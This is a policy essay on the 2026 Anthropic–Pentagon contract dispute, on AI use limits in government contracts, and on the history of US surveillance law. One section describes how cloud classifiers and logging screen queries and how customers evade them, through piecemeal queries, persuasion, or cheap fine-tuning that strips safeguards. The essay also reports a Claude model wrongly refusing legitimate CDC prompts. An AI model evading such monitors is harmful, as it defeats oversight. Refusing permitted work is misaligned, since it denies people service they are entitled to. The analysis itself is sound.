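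The supplier's interests are a more serious problem, because they can bias its reading of the law in either direction. A company has reason to accept doubtful readings if it wants to keep a large customer, and to object to lawful work if it wants to impress its staff or its other customers. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* stressed that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But the company largely judges that balance for itself, and it had already given up all but two of its limits when the Department asked. A clause allows a supplier to object but does not require it to.

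Still, a biased reader can be useful if its bias differs from the agency's. The players in Hart's game manage fairly well without a scorer even though each wants to win. An official who wants an operation to go ahead and a company that fears blame for it are likely to notice different weaknesses in the legal case, and each has to give the other reasons. The benefit disappears if the company wants the contract more than it fears blame.

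Allison-Hope and Levine, who advise companies on human rights, want suppliers to judge government uses by international human rights law. They consider notions such as ethics and safety too malleable, and they want to reduce the company's discretion. A supplier that followed their advice could cite the same public text to every government. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies are already expected to look for ways to honour those rights when local law conflicts with them. Allison-Hope and Levine also warn that a company which accepts "all lawful use" in Washington will find it harder to resist the same demand from a government with worse laws. But human rights law also has doubtful cases that somebody has to interpret. Their proposal supports limits that go beyond domestic law better than it supports clauses that repeat it.

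### What the red lines cover

A second reader also needs a clear text, and some of Anthropic's supporters doubted that it had one. Benjamin Wittes, who edits Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, backed the company's lawsuit and was glad that it was drawing lines at all. But Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, objected that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that match every visitor's face against pictures of known terrorists are mass surveillance, he wrote, and they are legal, while targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal".

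A ban on unlawful surveillance alone seemed redundant to Wittes, so he inferred that Anthropic meant to restrict some lawful surveillance, and he wanted to know which. He considered a definition that would allow only the communications surveillance Congress has authorised by statute, but found it too narrow because it would ignore satellite images, purchase records and medical files. He finally proposed that the ban should cover acquiring data but not analysing it, apply only to covert intelligence-gathering without a warrant or other legal process, and extend beyond communications to any bulk data on large numbers of Americans.

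Limiting the ban to acquisition would make it clearer, but it would no longer cover Amodei's example, the automated combination of purchased data. ACLU lawyers likewise argued that applying AI to bulk data could intrude on people far more severely than collecting it. Wittes thought Anthropic should keep Claude from spying on Americans but not regulate what the government does with data it has lawfully acquired. More precise drafting would not settle that disagreement. Wittes gave good examples of analysis that nobody should want to ban, including studies of vaccination patterns and a map of where Americans live in an area the military may bomb. A ban on using the system to build profiles of individual Americans from bulk data would permit both and still cover Amodei's example.

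A supplier that takes its definitions from surveillance law gets a precise clause but loses much of its independence in interpreting the law, because the agency knows the definitions better and wrote many of them. Mike Masnick's site Techdirt argued that the government has built these definitions over decades to permit bulk collection that a reasonable person would call mass domestic surveillance.

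Hart offers another reply, that no drafter can foresee every case. He wrote that people who try to fix the meaning of a rule completely in advance settle questions "in the dark" that they could settle better when the cases arise. This point has some force for a technology whose uses change within months, but it assumes that someone will decide the doubtful cases. If the parties have appointed nobody to do so, the doubt favours whoever runs the system. Wittes's criticism therefore damages the second-reader view more than it may first appear to, because a supplier that cannot say what its limit covers cannot make a useful objection.

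The civil-liberties groups partly agreed with him on this. They noted in a footnote to their brief reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information the government collects under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages. They thought this raised important questions about where the company had drawn its line, and saw it as a further reason to ask for clear limits.

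Wittes predicted that Anthropic would have to explain to the courts, in much more detail, what its position meant. But according to Parloff (2026), who reported on the July hearing in California for Lawfare, the central question in the litigation over the supply chain designation was whether the Department had made the designation to punish protected speech. A judge can answer that without deciding where mass surveillance begins. In a lawsuit over a breach of the clause, the judge would have to decide whether a particular use was mass surveillance, and Anthropic would need the definition that Wittes asked for.

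## The case that only statutes or technical controls do the work

Wittes wanted Anthropic to say what its limit covers. Other critics think no wording would make a contract a reliable safeguard. They think a use limit is too weak, whereas the Pentagon feared it would be too strong. Some want Congress to set the rules, while OpenAI puts more trust in its own control over the running system.

### Rules that bind only the people who signed

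The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took Anthropic's side in court but was alarmed that technology companies and the government were deciding how much privacy Americans have by negotiating contracts. It wrote that neither has a good record on civil liberties. EFF welcomed a chief executive who does the right thing but said that rights should not depend on one. It wants Congress and the courts to impose and enforce the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar view of bulk data purchases, saying in an interview that EFF quotes, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

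The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, a contract binds only its parties, and the public has no part in writing it. She gives OpenAI's amendment of 2 March as an example. Altman announced it on social media after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic and users had started a boycott, and no formal legal review prompted it. Terms that improve within days under public pressure could get worse as quickly once the public stops paying attention.

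A supplier's contractual limits also do not apply when the customer buys from another supplier. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

Tillipman sees some value in contract clauses that duplicate existing law. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she separates the scope of a restriction from its enforceability. Repeating the Fourth Amendment in a contract does not change what the amendment requires, but it can change the remedies, because the supplier can then allege a breach. Her main objection is timing, since the government interprets the clause first and the supplier's remedy comes after the conduct has happened.

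### The mirage argument

A more general criticism of use limits predates the dispute. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined the terms that AI companies attach to chatbots and downloadable models. They doubted that courts would enforce most of them.

The argument starts with ownership. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights, so it has force only if a copyright exists. A model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, may be purely functional and so outside copyright. AI companies mostly claim no ownership of what their models write, and under current law they probably could not. If nobody holds a copyright in the weights or the outputs, a copyright licence for them may have no force.

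The company can fall back on contract law, but Henderson and Lemley see two obstacles. First, federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, a doctrine called preemption, and courts in some places will not enforce a contract term against copying that copyright law allows. Second, if a user posts a model's output online, a stranger who picks it up has not agreed to the contract. Henderson and Lemley also expect little help from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks, or from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

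The companies' behaviour seemed to support this view. By late 2024 they had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms. Almost all licences for image generators such as Stable Diffusion banned making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users made them anyway. A lawsuit against the operators of websites that misused open models this way came from San Francisco's City Attorney, who was enforcing public law. Henderson and Lemley concluded that statutes, not "private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones, and that companies should rely more on technical measures.

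Much of this does not apply to a negotiated government contract. The agency signed the contract, so it is a party to the terms. A promise not to profile Americans with a hosted system has nothing to do with copying, so there is little basis for preemption. Tillipman adds that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that when an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the supplier's acceptable use policy is the starting point. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect bans on harmful uses to fare better in court than bans on building competing products. Their point about non-parties still applies where a model reaches the agency through a contractor, as Claude did through Palantir.

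California's AI Transparency Act offers another answer, although Henderson and Lemley cite it as an example of misplaced optimism. The act makes companies put hidden labels in AI-generated content. A company that licenses its system to others must also require licensees by contract to keep the labelling working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the labelling. The legislature could have relied on a public rule alone, but it evidently thought that a contract would add a supplier with the means and the duty to cut off a violator.

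### How a control in the cloud would stop a query

OpenAI criticised other AI companies that had "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work. It says its own red lines are easier to enforce because the Department reaches its models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs a "safety stack" of protective software at its own discretion, and cleared OpenAI staff are involved. It did not publish details of its screening, but such systems generally work in a similar way. They might, for example, screen an analyst's request to combine the purchased location records of a city's residents into a daily profile of each person.

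1. The request goes to servers that the supplier, or a cloud company working with it, controls. The analyst's agency never holds the model's weights, so it cannot send a request around the supplier's software.
2. A classifier, often a smaller model trained on examples of allowed and forbidden requests, reads the prompt and any attached data. It gives the request a score for how closely it resembles a forbidden use.
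3. If the score passes a threshold, the software refuses the request, holds it for a person to check, or lets it through with a flag.
4. Otherwise the main model answers, unless its training leads it to refuse. A second classifier can screen the answer before the analyst receives it.
5. The system logs the exchange. Reviewers search the log for patterns, because an analyst who asks about one resident at a time may never trigger the classifier. If they find a forbidden use, the supplier can adjust the classifier or suspend the account.

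For this to work, the supplier must be able to see the prompts and answers, or at least run software that checks them, and must connect requests from the same user. On a classified system, its reviewers also need clearance. OpenAI's cleared staff might fill that role, but the company says only that they are "in the loop". It does not say whether they read queries or can stop one. Henderson and Lemley point out that monitoring means examining material that may be confidential. Here, a reviewer looking for surveillance would have to read the private data of the people under surveillance.

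Even the full text of a prompt may not show the facts that decide whether a request is legal, such as whether a judge approved the search, how the agency obtained the records, or whether the people in them are Americans. A classifier can recognise bulk profiling but cannot tell whether it is unlawful. Before training one, the supplier must turn the rule into a description of forbidden requests. That is manageable when the contract itself bans building profiles from bulk data. If the contract instead bans whatever the law forbids, the engineers must first decide what the Fourth Amendment forbids, and the supplier again becomes a second interpreter of the law.

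Classifiers also make mistakes, and when forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags can be permitted ones. Suppose an agency sends a million requests a day and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches nine in ten forbidden requests, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, will flag nine forbidden requests and about a thousand permitted ones. If the software blocked everything it flagged, it would stop more than a hundred permitted requests for each forbidden one. The supplier can raise the threshold for flagging and miss more violations, or pay people with security clearances to review the flags.

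A determined customer may also get around the controls. Henderson and Lemley collected research showing that simple persuasion got some models to drop their refusals, and that customising a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar removed its safeguards. They also found that models would answer requests for medical, legal and financial advice that their makers' terms ruled out, so some terms had no control behind them. These findings date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the tricks may no longer work. But a supplier who lets an agency customise a model still has to check that the safeguards work afterwards.

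OpenAI's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, and it does not supply models that way. To explain why the Department could not use its models for mass surveillance, it cites the safety stack, the contract and existing law, but not cloud deployment. Keeping the models in the cloud would do little to prevent surveillance, since data centres are well suited to analysing the records of millions of people.

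### What Anthropic could see and control

Anthropic's position was almost the opposite of the one OpenAI describes. The Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the only safeguard left was the monitor, whose risk scores Anthropic could not read. In the steps above, the software would score the analyst's request without anyone at Anthropic finding out.

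Anthropic's role was to deliver the model to the Department or its main contractor. The court found that the model then stayed fixed and Anthropic had no access to it. Changing its behaviour required training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department tested before the Department decided whether to install it. The government offered no evidence against this account and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

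These facts are the sceptics' best evidence. The clause gave Anthropic too little power over the system to police the Department or threaten it.

Training still remains in the model after delivery, so a model can refuse a request without its maker seeing anything. But a model that judges from the prompt alone can refuse people it should help. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence.

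Amodei did not believe that OpenAI had a better answer. According to the court, a published account of his internal memorandum of 27 February reports that he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". This is weak evidence, because he was writing about a rival on the day it won the Department's business. OpenAI also has an interest in claiming that it can verify its own red lines, and the public cannot check that claim. EFF commented that technical assurances have never been enough to rein in surveillance agencies.

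### When a control blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's agreement lets the Department use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety stack. Tillipman says that if a classifier stops a lawful request, whether the Department's right or OpenAI's discretion prevails depends on terms the parties have not published.

Some evidence suggests that the Department would expect to win a dispute over technical safeguards. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January order for models free of "usage policy constraints" as covering such safeguards as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration's draft terms for civilian agencies would also bar AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government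 willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". His description implies that the Department tolerates the safeguards and could stop doing so.

A supplier that runs the servers has a practical advantage, though, because it can block a use at once and leave the agency to complain, whereas a supplier with only a contract clause has to complain after the agency has acted. Tillipman (2026) suggests in the abstract of *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that OpenAI's control over its infrastructure may constrain the government more than the clauses Anthropic wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argued in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Department publicly demanded a pure "all lawful use" contract but showed it was willing to accept functional restrictions.

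This is a problem for the veto objection, which applies better to a classifier than to a contract clause. A supplier that screens every request can stop a lawful operation, which Anthropic could not do. So either the Department allowed OpenAI a stronger form of the power it refused Anthropic, or OpenAI has less discretion than it says.

The conflict also shows why technical controls cannot replace contract terms. The supplier needs a contractual right to run its classifiers, to keep them running when the customer objects, and to see enough of the customer's use for them to work. Otherwise, the customer can demand their removal whenever they become inconvenient. A clause that repeats the law and secures none of these rights leaves the supplier in the same position as Anthropic.

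### Bills that would write the limits into law

Senate Democrats began drafting limits on AI within two weeks of the break with Anthropic. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March that Senator Adam Schiff was writing limits on AI in warfare and surveillance, and might attach them to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), it would ban the Department from using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation.

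Slotkin's bill met the same objection as Anthropic's clause. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that her office said US law already protects people against domestic mass surveillance and that the bill would prohibit it explicitly. According to a report on Newswav, the Pentagon insisted that it already complied with the guardrails she wanted. Yet Slotkin had told a committee hearing that there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI. The bill's text probably goes further than its promoters' summary. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as restricting domestic monitoring with AI that lacks an individualised legal basis. Bulk analysis of purchased records seems to lack such a basis, so the bill would resolve a disputed legal question as well as restate existing law.

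Statutes can also simply restate existing law. Another bill, which MeriTalk described alongside Slotkin's, would restrict the use of AI to acquire personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections". That wording forbids nothing new, but the bill would also protect staff who report misuse, allow anonymous reports, and apply its restrictions to the Department's help to other agencies. A rule that only repeats the law can still be useful if it comes with a way to uncover breaches.

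A statute needs someone to enforce it. EFF and the ACLU both complain that the government reads surveillance law loosely and resists court review, and the same officials would interpret a new statute. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on 2 June, would require senior approval within the Department for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, which leaves those decisions with the agency the bill is meant to restrain. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft said it was misleading to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

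A law limited to the Department would also miss some of the surveillance that worries EFF most. EFF's examples of agencies that already exploit commercial data include Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, both part of the Department of Homeland Security. A bill to stop the government from buying personal data passed the House in 2024, but the Senate blocked it.

The measure that advanced furthest in 2026 addresses weapons more than surveillance. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch,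 require records of how autonomous weapons select targets, and put into statute the Pentagon's existing rules on human judgment and weapons review.

Much of that repeats current policy, but the Department could no longer change it on its own. The Arms Control Association found the committee's text on domestic surveillance less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Slotkin had told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that she expected her own bill to go into the draft, which she took as a sign that both parties saw a need for limits.

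By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to put robust limits into the final bill.

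## Whether the conduct is unlawful, and who has decided

The redundancy view presupposes that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, as Sean Parnell said it did. Whether he was right depends on which surveillance he meant and on who had decided that it was illegal. Twice since 2001, the government has run large programmes that collected Americans' messages or call records under secret interpretations of the law that were later rejected. It also still buys personal data from commercial brokers, under an interpretation that the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on.

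### Four layers of rules

American surveillance law has several layers, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Rule | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment (1791) | Unreasonable searches by any government agency | The Supreme Court, by reading it differently; otherwise only a constitutional amendment |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA, 1978) | Electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes, mainly inside the United States or through American companies | Congress |
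| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | The intelligence agencies' other work, including most interception abroad | The president alone |
| Department directives and manuals | How the Department's staff apply the other rules | The Secretary of War, with the Attorney General's approval for intelligence rules on Americans' data |

Congress passed FISA after a Senate investigation showed that presidents of both parties had wiretapped activists and political opponents without warrants. To eavesdrop on someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must generally show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Congress also made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" for this kind of surveillance.

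Executive Order 12333 covers much of what FISA leaves out. The ACLU and its partner told the D.C. Circuit that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs warrantless programmes abroad under the order, and that these also capture Americans' communications because companies route and store Americans' data around the world. A president can rewrite the order without Congress and may not need to publish the change. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one.

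### Stellar Wind

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush learned that the NSA could do no more under existing law. Today in Civil Liberties History recounts that he responded by secretly ordering new intelligence activities. Under the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, the NSA intercepted international calls and emails that it suspected of involving terrorists, including those with one end in the United States. It also collected bulk records of telephone calls and internet traffic. FISA required a court order for the interceptions, but the government did not seek one.

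John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal justification for the surveillance programme. Executive agencies treat that office's opinions as binding. The programme began weeks before his first memo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. In an opinion of 2 November 2001, Yoo described FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure that the president could use but did not have to. He argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches that protect national security.

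This was hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress had called FISA's procedures exclusive, and it had provided for war by allowing surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. Yoo also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on how far a president may act against the will of Congress. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Offices of Inspectors General (2009) at five agencies reported the omission in a review ordered by Congress, and emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009) reproduces the passage.

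Few people could have pointed out the omission at the time. David Addington, an aide to Vice President Cheney, could personally decide who in the administration got access to the programme, Lincoln Daily News reported. Yoo was the only lawyer in his office with access until he left in 2003, so not even the head of the office could check his work. The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) noted that his opinions skipped the usual "rigorous peer review". Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in late 2003, later wrote that before he arrived even the NSA's lawyers could not see the Justice Department's analysis of the programme. The participating telephone companies received written assurances that the programme was lawful.

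Yoo's reading lasted about two and a half years. Goldsmith and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, found serious faults in it, and in March 2004 James Comey, standing in for a sick Attorney General, refused to certify the programme. Bush renewed the programme anyway, then changed it when Comey, the director of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign. Comey told the inspectors general that the earlier analysis had "entailed ignoring an act of Congress", as quoted in the Office of Speaker Pelosi's *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*.

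The revised programme continued on a different legal theory, that Congress had implicitly approved the surveillance when it authorised military force against those responsible for the attacks. The New York Times disclosed the interceptions in December 2005. Between 2004 and early 2007 the government moved the programme part by part under FISA court orders, and Bush let his own authorisation lapse. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which allowed much of the foreign interception without individual court orders. The rejection of Yoo's opinion therefore led the government to find other legal authority for most of the surveillance rather than end it.

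### The telephone records

The bulk collection of telephone records survived Stellar Wind. In May 2006 the FISA court approved it under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government demand business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. The argument went in steps:

1. A terrorist's unknown contacts may appear somewhere in the country's call records.
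2. Analysts can find them only by searching a complete set of records, including old ones.
3. The complete set is therefore relevant to the investigation, although nearly all the calls in it have nothing to do with terrorism.

On this reading, the companies handed over the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all calls every day, but not their content. The court still limited use of the records by allowing analysts to start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, but almost no limits on collection remained.

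The government's lawyers wrote this interpretation and a judge accepted it, which sets the episode apart from Stellar Wind. But the FISA court's first written opinion explaining why the statute allowed the programme came in August 2013, seven years after the first order. Members of the intelligence committees knew of the interpretation, other members of Congress had limited chances to read about it in classified papers, and the public knew nothing of it. Congress had modelled Section 215 on grand jury subpoenas, but Representative James Sensenbrenner, one of the law's main drafters, later told a court that the programme bore no relation to what such a subpoena could reach.

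Edward Snowden's disclosures ended the secrecy in June 2013. That December, two federal trial judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme within eleven days. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the executive branch, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* in May 2015. The judges reasoned that Congress had required records to be relevant to a particular investigation, but the government had treated its whole effort against terrorism as a single, endless investigation. They held that the statute's text "cannot bear the weight the government asks us to assign to it". They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's interpretation by renewing the law, because many members could not have known about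 it.

The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was already debating the matter. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed that June, ended bulk collection under Section 215 in late November 2015. The interpretation had been in force for nine years, seven of them in secret. At any point in those years, an official could have said the programme was lawful and pointed to a court order.

### Purchased data

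The official reading of the law on data that agencies buy has never been settled. It starts from the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Court reasoned that people who hand information to a company generally cannot expect it to remain private from the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a suspect's mobile phone company, because such records show a person's movements in detail and nobody can realistically avoid creating them. The police therefore needed a warrant.

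Location data also reaches brokers through apps, and agencies can buy it. The ACLU brief describes Locate X, a product to which US Special Operations Command bought access. A user draws a shape on a map, sees the tracked devices inside it, and can follow any of them elsewhere. Another broker, X-Mode, paid app developers to embed its code and sold data from apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app, to military customers. Parts of the Department have also bought "netflow" records, which can show which websites a person visits. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what telephone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover brokers, and the Department holds that FISA does not cover such purchases either.

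The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden's office in a January 2021 memorandum that it saw no need for a warrant for the location data it bought. It read *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that did not address purchases or national security techniques. The DIA had been buying the data, which included American phones, for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff could search with only internal approval. By its own count, it had granted that approval five times.

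The agency had some basis for this. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security". But the Court left that question open and did not decide it in the government's favour. The DIA's lawyers answered it themselves, and outsiders might never have learned their answer if Wyden had not asked.

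In January 2022 an advisory panel for the Director of National Intelligence listed theories for why *Carpenter* might not apply. Some data purchases might differ from the facts of the case, intelligence work might count as a "special need" with looser rules, and a seller might be able to consent to a search on behalf of the people in the data. The last theory draws on cases about shared homes, in which one occupant can let the police in unless another is present and objects. People whose phones appear in a broker's file can't object, because they don't know about the sale.

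The same panel wrote that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and connected cars had had the same effect. It also warned that officials could misuse the data to pry into private lives. The government kept the panel's report classified until June 2023. Guidelines issued in 2024 require intelligence agencies to limit sensitive collection "to the maximum extent feasible", so far as this is consistent with their mission. The ACLU considers this weak, and the qualification leaves the decision with the agency buying the data.

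### The geofence ruling

In June 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* made the law on location data less favourable to the agencies. The case arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. They then narrowed the list to three names in two further steps. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that the suspect had given up his privacy by letting Google record his movements.

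The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location records, even when the records cover a short period and even when a company holds them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared the records to emails, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own wherever they are stored. The Court left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

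*Chatrie* weakens the DIA's claim that *Carpenter* was a narrow exception, but it does not settle whether the same reasoning covers data the government buys. The majority wrote that the police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", according to *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a guide to the decision by the law firm WilmerHale. A government lawyer can reply that buying information is not demanding it. Both cases began with robberies, so an intelligence agency can still argue that the Court has not considered its work. The guide adds that the third-party doctrine survives in principle. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's reasoning could reach Amazon purchases and search histories, but he wrote that the holding had not ostensibly changed the law for such records.

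Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if the government needs a warrant to demand a person's movements from Google, it makes little sense to waive the warrant because an agency has paid a broker for the data. Laperruque works for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which supported Anthropic's position in court, but the argument is strong regardless of who makes it. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that the courts will settle the issue soon, because agencies conceal their purchases, which makes them hard to challenge, and *Chatrie* itself reached the Supreme Court seven years after the warrant. They expect agencies to keep finding distinctions, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement has done by arguing that data tied to a phone's advertising identifier, not its number, raises no constitutional problem.

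Congress could end the dispute with a statute. Don Bell of the Constitution Project told CyberScoop after the ruling that Congress should ban warrantless purchases. In November 2026, privacy groups were still asking for a ban in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026).

### What officials mean by "collect"

Agencies stretched the rules through official definitions, most of them public, as well as through secret opinions. Under the Pentagon's 1982 intelligence regulation, an agency had "collected" information only once an employee had received it for use, and electronic data only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. An NSA directive that the government released in 2013 defined collection as the intentional selection of particular communications for further processing. Under such definitions, an agency could store millions of people's records and accurately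 say, in its own terms, that it had not collected them.

A guest post on Astral Codex Ten uses this definition to explain an exchange from March 2013, when Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans" and Clapper said no. The definition explains only part of his answer. Clapper at first defended the answer by comparing collection to taking a book off a library shelf and reading it, but weeks later he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had been "clearly erroneous" because he had not been thinking of Section 215.

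Other words have a similar effect. Section 702 allows surveillance that "targets" foreigners abroad, and officials call the capture of Americans who communicate with them "incidental". "Publicly available" information in the Department's 2016 manual includes anything the public can buy. The manual's limits on intentionally collecting Americans' information may not cover a worldwide dataset that an agency says it bought to study foreigners, even if the agency expects to find millions of Americans in it.

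AI would make the older definition of "collect" much more permissive. If collection happens only when an employee receives information, a system that reads a whole population's records and shows an analyst ten names has collected only ten people's information. The Department closed this gap for its own intelligence components in 2016. Under a new manual, a component collects information when it receives it, whether or not it keeps it. The Department made this change without a court order and could undo it without Congress if the Attorney General agreed.

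### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies may search the results for Americans' messages without a warrant, which has been the main dispute in Congress over Section 702 for years.

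Congress failed to renew Section 702 of FISA, and its automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026. The surveillance continued because the FISA court had approved it for a year in March and a transition clause keeps existing orders in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The approval expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Wyden and others are holding out for a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal.

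If nothing passes, the agencies will generally have to return to individual court orders. In June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, asked the administration to identify what intelligence it might lose and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order could authorise interception abroad of the kind that Executive Order 12333 already covers. But FISA's older provisions remain in force, so an order authorising the same interception inside the United States would raise the question of whether a president may bypass the statute, which Yoo answered in secret in 2001.

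Searches of the existing data are also in dispute. In a ruling released in January 2025, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for an American resident's messages without a warrant. The FBI still conducts such searches under its own approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. Searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

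### Whose opinion binds the lawyers

On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, on the accountability of federal agencies. It makes the opinions of the president and the Attorney General on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States unless the president, or the Attorney General in writing, permits it.

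Part of this was already normal practice, since agencies followed the Office of Legal Counsel before 2025. The order makes the practice explicit and names the president personally as a source of binding legal opinions. The correction of Stellar Wind began in 2004, when Justice Department lawyers told the White House that the programme lacked a legal basis and refused to sign. A lawyer today can still give that advice in private, or resign, but cannot adopt a different opinion as the government's once the president has stated one. It is unclear whether the rule also restrains an inspector general who wants to report that a programme is unlawful, since inspectors general are executive employees too.

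The order does not bind judges, members of Congress or companies. When an agency signs an any-lawful-use clause, the order determines whose interpretation of "lawful" the agency's staff must follow. The supplier can still interpret the word differently, which gives some support to the second-reader view, although the order also leaves the agency's staff less room to agree with the supplier.

### Autonomous weapons

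The law on Anthropic's other limit, lethal autonomous warfare, is much simpler. The laws of war apply to every weapon, and Michael Dorf thinks using today's autonomous weapons would probably violate them. But no American statute specifically bans such weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

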